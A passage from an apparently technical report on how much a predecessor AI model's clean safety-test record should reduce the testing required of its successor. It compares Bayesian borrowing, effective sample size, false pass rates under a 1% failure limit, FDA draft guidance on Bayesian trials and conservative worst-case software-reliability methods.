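| What the analyst matches after 298 clean trials | Worth of Beta(3,199) |
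|---|---|
| Variance, probability scale | −11 |
| Average error, by the quick formula of Reimherr and colleagues | 27 |
| Probability that the rate is below 1% | −91 |

The middle figure comes from an approximation that needs only the means and variances of the prior and the baseline posterior. Reimherr and colleagues recommend it as a quick check, but it relies on large samples and is rough when there are no failures. Their more exact procedure repeatedly draws subsamples of the data. That doesn't help here because the 298 trials contain no failures, so no subsample does either.

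Using the old record can be right even when its worth is negative. If the predecessor is a guide to the successor, its two failures in 200 trials are a good reason to doubt a clean run by the successor. The record raises the number of clean trials the successor needs to pass from 298 to 427, as evidence of past failures should.

The opposite conflict is worse for safety, and variance is misleading there. Suppose the predecessor had 200 clean trials, giving Beta(1,201), and the successor fails five times in 100. The posterior mean is 2.0%, compared with 5.9% under a flat prior, and the posterior is much narrower. With a flat prior and a 5% failure rate, an evaluator would need about 750 trials to get a variance that small. Variance matching therefore values the old record at about 650 trials, even though the record makes the successor look safer than its own trials suggest. Expected squared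 error is a better measure. If the successor's true failure rate is 5%, the posterior mean has the same expected squared error after 100 trials with the old record as after about 60 trials without it, so the record is worth about −40 trials.

### Planning before the results exist

A developer who wants a shorter test needs to know the number of trials before running them. Arena and colleagues therefore object that measures computed after the data are collected are valuable for diagnosing a finished analysis but cannot be used to plan sample size. Reimherr and colleagues partly agree, describing measures computed before the data are collected as most useful for design.

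The objection applies fully to the mOPESS, which requires the observed results. It applies less to the ECSS, whose formula uses an assumed true value and averages over the results that value would produce. An evaluator can compute such a measure for several plausible successor rates before testing begins.

For Beta(3,199), a flat baseline and 298 planned trials, the table gives the number of trials the baseline analysis would have to add, or could drop, to match the expected squared error of the posterior mean. This method uses the same error as the ECSS and counts trials as Reimherr and colleagues do.

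| Successor's true rate | Worth of Beta(3,199) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −109 |
| 0.3% | −43 |
| 0.5% | 54 |
| 1% | 417 |
| 2% | 450 |
| 5% | −102 |

The prior helps most when the true rate is near the prior's mean of 1.5%. The figures there exceed 202 partly because the prior happens to be so close to the truth, and partly because the flat baseline pulls estimates of low rates upwards. The prior hurts if the successor is much better or much worse than its predecessor.

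To get a single planning figure, the evaluator can average the squared errors over a distribution of plausible rates and match the averages. If that distribution is the prior, Beta(3,199), the prior is worth about 256 trials. If it is Beta(1,249), which has a mean of 0.4%, the prior is worth about −19. Averaging answers the objection that no number is available in advance, but the number depends on which rates the evaluator considers plausible. Averaging over the prior assumes that the old record is a fair guide, which is in doubt. An evaluator who firmly believed Beta(1,249) would use it as the prior, so in planning it serves to test how much the prior's worth changes if the successor differs from the record.

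Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo also propose an adaptive design in which investigators calculate the ECSS at an interim analysis, partway through the trial, and use it to adjust the number of patients still to be recruited. They argue that the ECSS is the right measure here because the aim is to spare current patients, not historical ones.

An AI evaluator could similarly pause after 100 trials, but when failures are rare, conflict with the old record is slow to appear. Under Beta(3,199), the successor has a 30% chance of completing its first 100 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 90%. A run without failures would therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of only three, which is weak evidence about whether the old record applies. The evaluator would still have to decide the remaining credit largely on the old evidence.

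## The view that borrowing must not let more bad models pass

An earlier model's record can make the estimate of its successor's failure rate more accurate and still lead to a worse decision about whether to pass it. Drug regulators have traditionally judged a test by its decisions. By their standard, a test should rarely pass a model whose true failure rate is at the limit, whatever anyone believed about the model beforehand. The probability of such a false pass is called the type I error rate, and the probability of passing a model whose true failure rate is below the limit is called the test's power.

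With a flat prior, the 1% rule requires 298 clean trials. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time passes all of them with probability 0.99^298, or 5.0%. If the evaluator gives full credit for 200 clean trials on the predecessor, the new model needs only 98 more, and the probability that this same model passes rises to 0.99^98, or 37%.

| Successor's true failure rate | Passes with 298 clean trials | Passes with 98 clean trials |
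|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 61% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 37% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 14% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 5.1% |

The shorter plan passes more good models, which benefits the developer and users waiting for a better model. But about one time in seven it also passes a model whose failure rate is twice the 1% limit, compared with about one time in 400 for the longer plan. The shorter plan's false pass rate falls to 5% only for a model with a 3% failure rate, so by the traditional standard the evaluator has tested for a 3% limit while reporting a 1% limit.

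### The case for a guarantee that ignores beliefs

The developer, the evaluator and an outside reviewer may disagree about how informative the old results are about the new model. The 5% figure holds for all of them because it requires only that the trials be independent and come from the stated population, so none of them has to accept another's prior. That matters when the developer supplies the old results, proposes the discount and profits from a pass.

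Retesting is necessary because an update can make a model worse, even if its predecessor had a clean record. The guarantee also covers this case, in which the predecessor's record is misleading and a plan that relies on it has the least new evidence to correct the mistake.

Repeated attempts make a high false pass rate more serious. Suppose a developer may resubmit a rejected model after a trivial change, and the evaluator restarts the count of new trials each time. A model that fails 1% of trials then has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts under the 298-trial plan, and a 75% chance under the 98-trial plan.

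Even the flat-prior rule can have a false pass rate above 5%. If the successor fails once in its first 298 trials, the evaluator might continue to 472 trials, which is enough to satisfy the rule with one failure. Allowing this extension raises the false pass rate at the limit from 5.0% to 7.6%. To hold the rate to 5%, the evaluator would have to fix the stopping rule in advance and include every way of passing in the calculation.

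### Why no borrowing method escapes the trade-off

In *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (2019), Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth proved that borrowing generally cannot increase power without also increasing false passes, even if the method borrows only when the old and new results agree.

The old results are already fixed when testing of the successor begins, so any pass rule, however it uses them, amounts to a list of the new results that lead to a pass. With 298 trials and the flat prior, the successor passes only if it has no failures. A borrowing method might also let it pass with one failure.

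For a question such as whether a model's failure rate is below 1%, there is a uniformly most powerful test, which passes the model when the number of failures is low enough. Among all tests that use the same number of trials and keep the false pass rate (the type I error rate) within a given limit, this test has the highest power at every failure rate below 1%. A borrowing rule that stays within the same limit is one of those tests, so it can at best match the most powerful test. If a borrowing rule passes good models more often, it must also have a higher false pass rate.

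The proof has two main conditions, and both hold for the 1% rule. The first is that a uniformly most powerful test exists, as it does for one-sided questions about a single failure rate. Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues extend the result to many comparisons between two groups, where a uniformly most powerful test exists only among unbiased tests, meaning those that reject a false hypothesis at least as often as a true one. The second condition is that the analyst treats the old data as fixed.

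The second condition explains why pooling old and new data can look harmless. Suppose the evaluator assesses the whole plan before testing either model, and both models fail 1% of the time. The short test is available only if the predecessor completes 200 clean trials, so the successor's chance of passing this way is 0.99^200 × 0.99^98, again 5.0%. But if the predecessor fails 0.1% of the time and the successor 1%, the chance is 31%. Once the predecessor has completed its clean run, the successor's chance of passing is 37% in either case.

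An evaluator could restore the 5% guarantee by demanding a higher posterior probability. With the prior Beta(1,201), the threshold would have to rise from 95% to about 99.3%, and the successor would again need 298 clean trials. To stop at 98 trials and keep to 5%, the evaluator would have to randomly pass only 13% of clean runs. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would then pass about 12% of the time, because 98 trials do not provide enough evidence about a 1% limit.

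### Forty children and forty adults

Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues illustrate the proof with a planned trial of a cancer drug in 40 children. The investigators want to show that the response rate exceeds 20%, with a type I error rate of at most 5%. Without outside data, they need 13 responders, which gives an actual error rate of 4.3%. An earlier trial of the same drug had 12 responders among 40 adults.

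The table shows what happens when the investigators add the adult data and keep the usual 95% threshold for the posterior probability. The last column gives the power if 30% of children respond, the same rate as among the adults.

| Method | Responders needed | Type I error rate | Power at a 30% response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Power prior, adults at half weight | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
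| Robust mixture, equal weights | 11 | 16% | 69% |
| Hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Power prior, weight set by the data | 11 | 16% | 69% |

The two methods with the highest error rate, the robust mixture and the power prior with a weight set by the data, both borrow more when the new data resemble the old. That power prior borrows the adult data in full whenever 9 to 16 children respond, because those results look compatible with the adult rate. The cutoff between success and failure falls within that range. Raising the threshold to between 97% and 99%, depending on the method, returns the requirement to 13 responders in every case and removes the extra power.

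A borrowing rule can also do worse than ignoring the old data. In a deliberately absurd example, the investigators borrow from a larger adult trial only if the two response rates match exactly. With a threshold strict enough to control the error rate, 12 responders count as a success, but 13, 14 or 15 do not.

Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues point out that the observations a prior is worth cannot improve both the type I error rate and the power at once. An effective sample size of 202 may correctly describe the information in Beta(1,201), but a test that has to keep its false pass rate at 5% does not gain 200 trials from that prior.

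### A robust mixture barely helps

The robust mixture, which gives some weight to the possibility that the old record is irrelevant, is the usual protection against a misleading prior. With 80% weight on Beta(1,201) and 20% on the flat prior, the successor needs 100 clean trials to pass. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, almost the same as with Beta(1,201) alone.

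Stronger hedges reduce the false pass rate further, but slowly. With equal weights, the successor needs 106 clean trials and the false pass rate is 34%. Replacing the flat prior with Beta(1,19), which describes a plausible bad model, raises the requirement to 158 trials and lowers the false pass rate to 20%.

The mixture can discount the old record only after unexpected results, and a model whose failure rate is at the limit often produces none in 100 trials. Even if the successor fails three times in 100 trials, which is three times the limit, the 80/20 mixture still puts 91% of its weight on the old record. The successor wouldn't pass with three failures anyway, so the discount mostly comes when it can no longer change the decision.

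### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept all these figures and still reject the standard. The type I error rate is the probability of passing a successor if its failure rate is exactly 1%, and it does not reflect how likely that failure rate is. An evaluator who has just passed a model wants to know the probability that this model is bad, which depends on what share of the models tested are bad.

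If the failure rates of 1,000 successors followed Beta(1,201), the distribution that the predecessor's record implies, about 867 successors would have rates below the limit and 133 would have rates at or above it.

| Plan | Good models passed | Bad models passed | Bad models among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 clean trials | 400 | 3 | 0.7% |
| 98 clean trials | 639 | 33 | 5.0% |

On this view, the shorter plan does what the pass rule was meant to do, since 95% of the models it certifies are below the limit. The longer plan is much stricter than the rule requires, and it rejects 239 more good models to stop about 31 more bad ones.

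Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek make a related argument about drugs in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. The type I error rate is calculated on the assumption that a drug has no effect. They argue that if substantial earlier evidence already contradicts that assumption to some extent, the error rate is no longer a meaningful measure of the design.

This argument is weaker for the 1% limit. A failure rate of 1% is still quite plausible after a good record. Beta(1,201) gives a 13% probability to rates of 1% or more, and the prior from three earlier generations with a typical rate of 1% gives them 50%. Averaging over the bad models also helps only modestly. The shorter plan passes 37% of models exactly at the limit and 25% of the bad models in the example (33 of 133).

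Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues think investigators with relevant outside data should give up strict control of the type I error rate rather than stop borrowing, and should weigh the consequences of the two kinds of error. They cite epilepsy studies in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted historical controls although the type I error rate could reach 100%. An evaluator who gave full credit for 298 clean trials on a predecessor would also have a type I error rate of 100%, because every successor would pass untested.

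Some investigators openly accept the trade-off. In *Bayesian methods*, a paper on sepsis trials, the investigators planning the TIGRIS trial use an earlier trial to form a prior that favours the treatment. They acknowledge that their analysis has more than a 5% chance of finding a benefit if the treatment has no effect, and that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power.

An evaluator could do the same by stating what false pass rate a good record justifies. For example, accepting a 10% false pass rate at the limit reduces the requirement to 230 clean trials, and accepting 20% reduces it to 161. Stating the rate makes the extra risk explicit, whereas subtracting an ESS from the test budget hides it.

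### The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026

The FDA addressed this dispute in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft for companies seeking approval of such products. The draft offers several ways to set the criterion for success, which is usually that the posterior probability of a sufficient benefit must exceed some number c.

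For a calibrated criterion, the company chooses c so that the type I error rate stays below a fixed level, typically 2.5%. The FDA considers this approach suitable when a trial uses Bayesian methods to manage a complicated adaptive design, or when the prior contains no relevant outside information. At the 2.5% level, a strict test of the 1% limit would need 368 clean trials.

With an uncalibrated criterion, the company and the FDA interpret the posterior probability directly. If the probability that the drug works is 98%, they ask whether a 2% chance that it doesn't is acceptable in the circumstances. The FDA says this approach can be appropriate when the analysis borrows outside data, as long as the prior reflects those data accurately and comprehensively. Gelman and colleagues call the change "a major break from the past".

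The FDA also allows criteria based on the consequences of each mistake. If an evaluator considers a false pass 19 times as bad as rejecting a good model, minimising the expected loss gives a threshold of 95%. If the ratio is 99 to one, the threshold is 99%. At that threshold, with full credit for 200 clean predecessor trials, the successor needs 258 clean trials instead of 98, and the false pass rate at the limit falls to 7.5%. Treating a false pass as more harmful can therefore remove most of the reduction in trials, even if the evaluator accepts the prior.

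An uncalibrated criterion still has to be tested in simulation. The FDA asks companies to examine what happens when the new data conflict with the prior, and the scenarios must include a drug with no effect. The equivalent for an AI model is a successor at the limit, so the test plan would include the 37% figure even though no fixed ceiling applied to it.

### One prior for the analysis, another for checking it

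The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company combines with the new data, from the design prior, which describes the true values that might occur. The company simulates trials using the design prior to find out how often its plan leads to a correct decision. Using the same distribution for both assumes that the analysis prior is right, so the FDA recommends trying several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones.

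This shows the weakness in the example of 1,000 successors, which used Beta(1,201) for both purposes. In the table below, the evaluator always requires 98 or 298 clean trials, but the successors come from populations with different average failure rates.

| Design prior | Average failure rate | Bad models among those passed, 98 trials | Bad models among those passed, 298 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
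| Beta(1,201) | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Beta(1,99) | 1% | 14% | 1.9% |
| Beta(1,49) | 2% | 23% | 3.1% |

If successors are on average four times as likely to fail as the record suggests, almost a quarter of the models that pass the short test are bad. The longer test keeps that share below 5% in all three cases. Both sides can use this calculation, because it gives the share of passing models that are bad, which is what the Bayesian asks about, and shows how much that share depends on the developer's assumption that the successor resembles the predecessor.

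### When old data are relevant, and how far to discount them

The FDA expects a company to identify all the relevant evidence, including evidence against its case, and to set the rules for choosing sources in advance. The company should check whether the old and new studies had similar patients, treatment conditions and outcomes, and whether they measured those outcomes in the same way. It should also check how recent the old data are and whether medical practice has changed since. It should normally have data on individual patients, so that it can adjust for differences between the studies. An AI developer who submitted only an earlier model's total number of failures would not meet this standard, because nobody could check which prompts produced them.

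The FDA also asks whether a trial without borrowing is feasible. Companies have proposed informative priors mainly for children's medicines and rare diseases, where there may not be enough patients. An AI evaluator can usually run more trials. Their cost is a reason to want credit for earlier models' results, but it is not the same kind of obstacle as a shortage of patients.

Even relevant data often need a discount. In the FDA's example, a company uses the results of adult trials as the prior for a trial in children. Without a discount, the adult evidence alone would meet the usual criterion for success and could overwhelm the children's results, whatever they were. The FDA suggests keeping the prior centred near the adult result but making it wider. It doesn't prescribe a method or amount of discounting.

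Companies can use a static discount, which stays the same whatever the new results are, or a dynamic one, which gives the old data less weight as the new results diverge from them. The FDA notes that dynamic methods often perform better when the old and new data conflict but require more choices, such as how quickly the borrowing should decline. It also argues that these methods limit the increase in the type I error rate, because they borrow little when the data are incompatible with the prior. That reasoning works for outcomes that reveal a difference quickly, but it fails for the 80/20 mixture and the 1% limit because a bad successor often produces a clean run in those cases.

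### Reporting ESS as a range

The FDA advises companies to report the ESS over "the entire plausible range of outcomes", together with summaries such as the maximum and the mean. It does not choose between the competing formulas for ESS.

For the prior from three earlier generations with τ = 0.5, that would mean reporting that the prior is worth 357 trials on average, but about 100 if the successor's failure rate is 3.0% and about 930 if it is 0.32%. A reviewer could then see that the average depends heavily on the successor being good, and that the prior is worth least for the bad models that the test is supposed to catch.

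The FDA also suggests comparing the ESS with the number of new observations. Beta(1,201) has an ESS of 202, so in a test with 98 new trials the prior supplies about two thirds of the total. If the prior is dynamic, the company should recalculate its contribution after the test, because the new results change it.

The FDA advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a company has borrowed. Borrowing assumes that the old data are relevant, so the agency considers it inconsistent to judge the amount borrowed by what would happen if the drug had no effect. This is sensible advice about measuring a prior, but it doesn't set a limit on how many bad products a decision rule may approve. An evaluator can report the ESS as a measure of information and the false pass rate as a measure of risk.

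### REBYOTA and the comments on the draft

The FDA's main example of borrowing from an earlier trial is REBYOTA, which is made from donated gut bacteria and prevents repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial used a Bayesian model to include data from a placebo-controlled phase 2 study. The analysis supported the product's effectiveness, and the FDA approved it in 2022.

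REBYOTA is a stronger precedent than borrowing placebo patients in an early study because its borrowed data contributed to a final approval. But both of its trials tested the same product, whereas an evaluator who borrows from an earlier model uses results on one product to approve a changed one. The draft doesn't state how many patients the phase 2 data were worth. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) asked the FDA to explain how similar the two trials were and whether the prior described the treatment effect or each group of patients separately.

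AACR also wanted clearer advice on calculating ESS for robust mixtures and on fixing the mixture weights in advance. These choices can raise an AI successor's requirement from 100 clean trials to 158. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, warned that the right discount for pilot data can be hard to find when the pilot and main studies disagree.

Industry groups mostly wanted more freedom to borrow. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization objected to the guidance's emphasis on cases where ordinary trials are hard to run. It argued that relevant evidence has scientific value even when a company could do without it. It also asked the FDA to specify when calibration is required and when it is optional, and AACR made a similar request.

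Some Bayesian statisticians had the opposite worry, that the FDA still gives calibration too large a role. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, cites Frank Harrell's objection that mixing Bayesian decisions with limits on long-run error rates creates confusion. Gelman and colleagues support the FDA's change but recognise that a company could choose a favourable prior. They recommend that companies state the prior clearly and let reviewers assess how much it affects the result.

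The FDA's guidance was still a draft in June 2026, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026). Duke-Margolis notes that China's drug regulator has issued guidance on borrowing outside data, and that the European Medicines Agency expects to publish a paper on Bayesian methods in 2028.

The draft guidance doesn't apply to medical devices, which companies revise from one generation to the next much as developers revise AI models. According to *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, a tutorial review, results for a device can vary substantially between generations. The FDA's device centre has accepted Bayesian trials for longer than its drug centre. Yet Wilson and Mortillo, in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, report that the device centre has not adopted the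 guidance. They add that it has recently seemed more comfortable with Bayesian designs that a company can also justify by their type I error rate.

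## The view from software reliability that only worst-case credit is safe

Engineers who certify the software in reactor shutdown systems and railway signals also have to decide how much weight to give an old system's record when assessing its replacement. The international standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, so even a slightly changed version gets no credit. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system and the old record remains relevant. They use conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed largely at City, University of London. The assessor states only the few beliefs that can be justified from the evidence, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the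 worst conclusion that any of those priors gives.

### One defensible belief and the worst prior that fits it

The method grew out of disputes like the one over Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the early 1990s. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount the dispute in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The station's software-based protection system was meant to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware backup. But nobody had stated how confident they were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

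Bishop and his co-authors doubt that an expert can describe a whole prior distribution, but an expert might be able to defend a single point on it, such as 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of the probability falls on a system that always fails, so the expected failure rate is just over 1%. That is about ten times the one in 1,000 that Bishop and his co-authors had seen assessors treat as a certain upper limit on the strength of such a belief. They warn that assuming the worst case can be "very unforgiving" until the system has a long record of running without failure.

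Clean trials reduce the worst case because a system that always fails could not have produced them. Suppose the assessor has confidence 1−α that the failure rate is at most y, and the system then completes n clean trials. The worst prior puts probability 1−α at exactly y and probability α at a single higher rate z, which gives an expected failure rate of

S = [(1−α) × y × (1−y)^n + α × z × (1−z)^n] / [(1−α) × (1−y)^n + α × (1−z)^n].

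The analyst chooses z to make S as large as possible. A higher z makes the system worse but also makes n clean trials less likely, so the z that maximizes S falls as testing continues. At the maximum, z = (1+nS)/(n+1).

For example, suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Before testing, the worst expected rate is 10.1%. After 298 clean trials, z is about 0.45% and the worst expected rate is 0.113%. More trials bring it closer to 0.1% but never below, because the assessor has given no reason to think the rate might be lower.

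The 1% pass rule asks for a probability instead of an average, so its worst prior is different. If the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, the worst prior puts θ at ε and the rest at exactly 1%, where a model is most likely to produce clean trials while still deserving to fail. The successor passes when

θ(1−ε)^n ≥ 19 × (1−θ) × 0.99^n.

With 90% confidence in a rate of at most 0.1%, this takes 83 clean trials, and with 50% confidence it takes 326.

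The same calculation shows how much of a prior's credit comes from its shape. An assessor might accept some of the probabilities implied by Beta(1,201), the prior based on 200 predecessor trials without a failure, but not the whole distribution.

| What the assessor accepts from Beta(1,201) | Clean trials needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 87% probability that the rate is below 1% | No number is enough |
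| 45% probability that it is below 0.3% | 445 |
| 18% below 0.1%, 63% below 0.5% and 87% below 1% | 196 |
| The whole distribution | 98 |

The first statement can never lead to a pass, because it allows the good models to have rates just under 1% and the bad ones to have rates of exactly 1%, and no test can tell these apart. The second is close to the most useful single statement available, but with it the successor still needs more than the 298 trials required with a flat prior. Three statements together bring the number down to 196. The remaining 98 trials of credit come from the smooth curve between and beyond those points, which the analyst chose because it makes the arithmetic easy.

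### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to two systems, an old one and a new one that does the same job in the same environment and is probably no worse. Regulators already use informal versions of this idea. The FDA clears some medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before.

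They describe the assessor's beliefs by a joint distribution, which assigns probabilities to pairs of failure rates, one for the old system and one for the new. Unlike the hierarchical priors used to pool several generations, this approach doesn't require the assessor to specify the whole distribution. The assessor states only some facts about the old rate and a confidence c that the new rate is no higher:

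P(new rate ≤ old rate) = c.

In the simplest of their four scenarios, the assessor knows the old rate exactly. Suppose it is 0.001 and c is 0.95. With 95% probability the new rate is at most 0.001, so the worst it can be is 0.001. With 5% probability it is higher, and nothing rules out a rate of 1. The worst expected rate is therefore

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%, some fifty times the old rate. Almost all of it comes from the doubt about whether the new system is better. Even a perfect predecessor would reduce it only to 5%.

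In the second scenario the assessor has only a confidence bound on the old system's failure rate, such as 99% confidence that it is at most 0.1%. If c is 90%, then in the worst case the 1% doubt about the old system and the 10% doubt about the improvement do not overlap, so they add up to 11%. The probability that the new rate is at most 0.1% is then 89%, and the worst expected rate is 11.1%. The third scenario adds some probability that the old system never fails, and the fourth gives a complete distribution for its failure rate, with or without that possibility.

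Failure-free trials on the new system soon remove most of the pessimism. The figures below, from Littlewood and his co-authors, are the worst-case expected failure rates when c is 90%.

| What the assessor believes about the old rate | After 1,000 clean trials | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% confidence that it is at most 0.1% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| The same, with a 50% chance that it is zero | 0.036% | 0.0037% |
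| Beta(1,1000), with a mean of 0.1% | 0.067% | 0.026% |
| 50% chance of zero, otherwise Beta(1,1000) | 0.025% | 0.0028% |

In the first row, the bound can't fall below 0.1%, however long the test. In the third, it can't fall below about 0.01%, the 10th percentile of the old system's distribution. This is because, in the worst case, the 10% doubt about the improvement applies to just the cases where the old system was best. Only the rows where the old system may have been perfect have no such floor.

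That exception probably won't help an AI evaluator. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a study of self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao (2022) say that the cars' software can't be expected to be free of faults because it relies on imperfect machine learning. For the same reason, a language model can't be expected to resist every attack in a large population.

Depending on c, using the old record can reduce or increase the number of trials needed. When c is 90% and the old rate has a complete distribution, supporting an expected rate of 0.0114% takes 100,000 failure-free trials, compared with about 40,400 for the textbook calculation that ignores the old system and requires 99% confidence. When c is 100%, supporting a rate of 0.0026% takes 100,000 trials instead of about 175,000. The comparison is rough because the method that uses the old record bounds an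 average, while the textbook calculation gives a confidence limit.

Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which an assessor has assigned a value to c. They suggest that 0.5 would be cautious when programmers fix a known bug, because such fixes succeed more often than they make things worse. Adding an independent safety check to an otherwise unchanged system could justify a much higher value. Such judgments can still be wrong. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, and the belief that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it was mistaken.

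### Why certain improvement doesn't justify the old prior

Littlewood and his co-authors show that the seemingly cautious choice of using a predecessor's distribution as the prior for its successor is optimistic once testing starts, even if the evaluator is certain that the successor is no worse.

A small example proves this. Suppose the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 1, and the new system's rate is 0.001 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The new system is then never worse than the old one, and its expected failure rate before testing is about 0.25, half the old system's.

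Now run one clean trial. Under the old system's distribution, the trial rules out a rate of 1, so the expected rate falls to 0.001. But a new system with a rate of 0.5 survives one trial half the time, so its expected rate is

(0.999 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.999 + 0.5) ≈ 0.167.

An evaluator who used the old distribution as the prior would underestimate the new system's expected failure rate by a factor of 167. The improvement turned a system that would have failed immediately into one that is still bad but can pass a short test.

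The effect is smaller with a realistic distribution, but it grows with testing. Littlewood and colleagues give the worst case when the old system's failure rate has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution and the new system is certain to be an improvement. The middle column shows the figures from ordinary updating of the same distribution.

| Clean trials on the new system | Expected rate, old distribution used as prior | Worst expected rate, improvement certain |
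|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047% | 0.050% |
| 10,000 | 0.0083% | 0.0138% |
| 100,000 | 0.0009% | 0.0026% |

For the 1% pass rule, suppose that Beta(1,201) correctly describes the predecessor's failure rate and that the successor is certain to be no worse. In the worst case, any predecessor rate of 1% or more becomes exactly 1% in the successor, and any lower rate stays the same. The successor then needs 151 clean trials to pass instead of 98.

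If improvement is less than certain, the worst case also turns some of the best predecessors into successors at the limit. Adding this gives:

| Confidence that the successor is no worse | Clean trials needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 151 |
| 95% | 207 |
| 90% | 255 |
| 85% | 300 |
| 80% | 344 |

With confidence of about 85% or less, the predecessor's 200 clean trials save nothing compared with a flat prior. A developer who proposes the 98-trial test can't defend it by arguing that the successor is surely at least as good, because that argument justifies a reduction to 151 trials at best. Cutting the other 53 trials requires an assumption about how the successor's failure rate is distributed. The worst-case calculation also doesn't control false passes in the way regulators traditionally require. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass the 151-trial test 22% of the time.

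### When a longer clean record earns less credit

Salako, Strigini and Zhao examine the effect of more specific claims of improvement. The assessor may have confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, and also that each system meets an engineering goal, a target failure rate well below the required limit. The assessor can also limit the claim of improvement to cases where the old system is good enough, or make separate claims for good and poor old systems.

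In one of their examples, a self-driving car moves from one city to another where conditions are probably no harder. The company wants to be 95% confident that the car causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. For each city, it is already 90% confident that the car meets a goal 100 times stricter. Without evidence from the first city, the worst-case calculation requires 75.5 million miles without a fatality in the second. As the car drives more miles without a fatality in the first city, this requirement can fall to zero, but it eventually rises again and grows without limit.

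The same formula applies to the 1% limit. Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that each model fails at most 0.1% of the time, and 95% confident that the successor is no worse than its predecessor.

| Clean trials on the predecessor | Clean trials the successor needs to pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83 |
| 1 | 89 |
| 50 | 71 |
| 200 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 123 |
| 5,000 | 566 |

The first 200 predecessor trials reduce the number of trials the successor needs by 34, but 5,000 raise it to almost seven times what it would be without any record. This is because the 5% doubt about the improvement allows a predecessor that never fails to be followed by a successor that fails exactly 1% of the time. The longer the predecessor runs without failing, the more probable it is that it never fails, and in the worst case every such predecessor is followed by a successor with that 1% failure rate.

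The increase from 83 to 89 after a single clean trial has a similar cause. The stated beliefs allow a predecessor that always fails to be followed by a good successor. One clean trial on the predecessor rules out that combination, which removes some of the probability that the successor is good.

Claiming improvement separately for good and poor predecessors slows the eventual rise but does not stop it. Salako and colleagues leave to future work the stronger claim that the same confidence in improvement holds whatever the old failure rate. They also warn that it is unethical and dangerous for assessors to compare several forms of the claim and pick whichever gives the best result.

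### Doubt about whether trials are independent

So far every calculation has assumed independent trials. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) include doubt about this assumption in the worst case. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The trials are independent if λ equals x. If λ is higher, both failures and successes cluster. If λ = 1, every trial has the same result as the one before, so the probability of n clean trials is 1−x however large n is. A model with a 1% failure rate would then have a 99% chance of completing a test of any length without a failure.

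This extreme case could matter, because a scorer that misses every failure would produce the same results, as would a set of prompts that all happen to be easy. In examples with three different Beta priors and a 5% probability of positive correlation, the worst-case confidence in the system rose at first as clean trials accumulated, then fell towards zero.

The 1% rule behaves the same way. If we start with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and a 1% probability that the trials are positively correlated, the successor needs 100 clean trials to pass instead of 83. Confidence peaks at about 98% after some 450 clean trials, drops below 95% again after about 1,565, and is only 38% after 5,000. Even a model with a 0.1% failure rate would be very unlikely to complete 5,000 independent trials without a failure, so such a long clean run suggests that the trials are correlated.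 If the probability of correlation is 5%, confidence never gets above 93% and the model can't pass.

The later paper by Salako and Zhao also covers tests with failures. A few failures among many successful trials can help in the long run, because they rule out the extreme case in which every result repeats the last, but each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. Negative correlation, where failures tend to be spread out, has almost no effect on confidence when the test has no failures.

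A small doubt about whether trials are independent can greatly raise the failure rate an assessor has to allow for. In one of their examples, a system completes 100,000 trials without failure. If the assessor is certain that the trials are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. If they see a 0.35% chance that the trials are positively correlated, the limit at 99% confidence rises to 10%. However, a small enough doubt makes little difference if the system might never fail.

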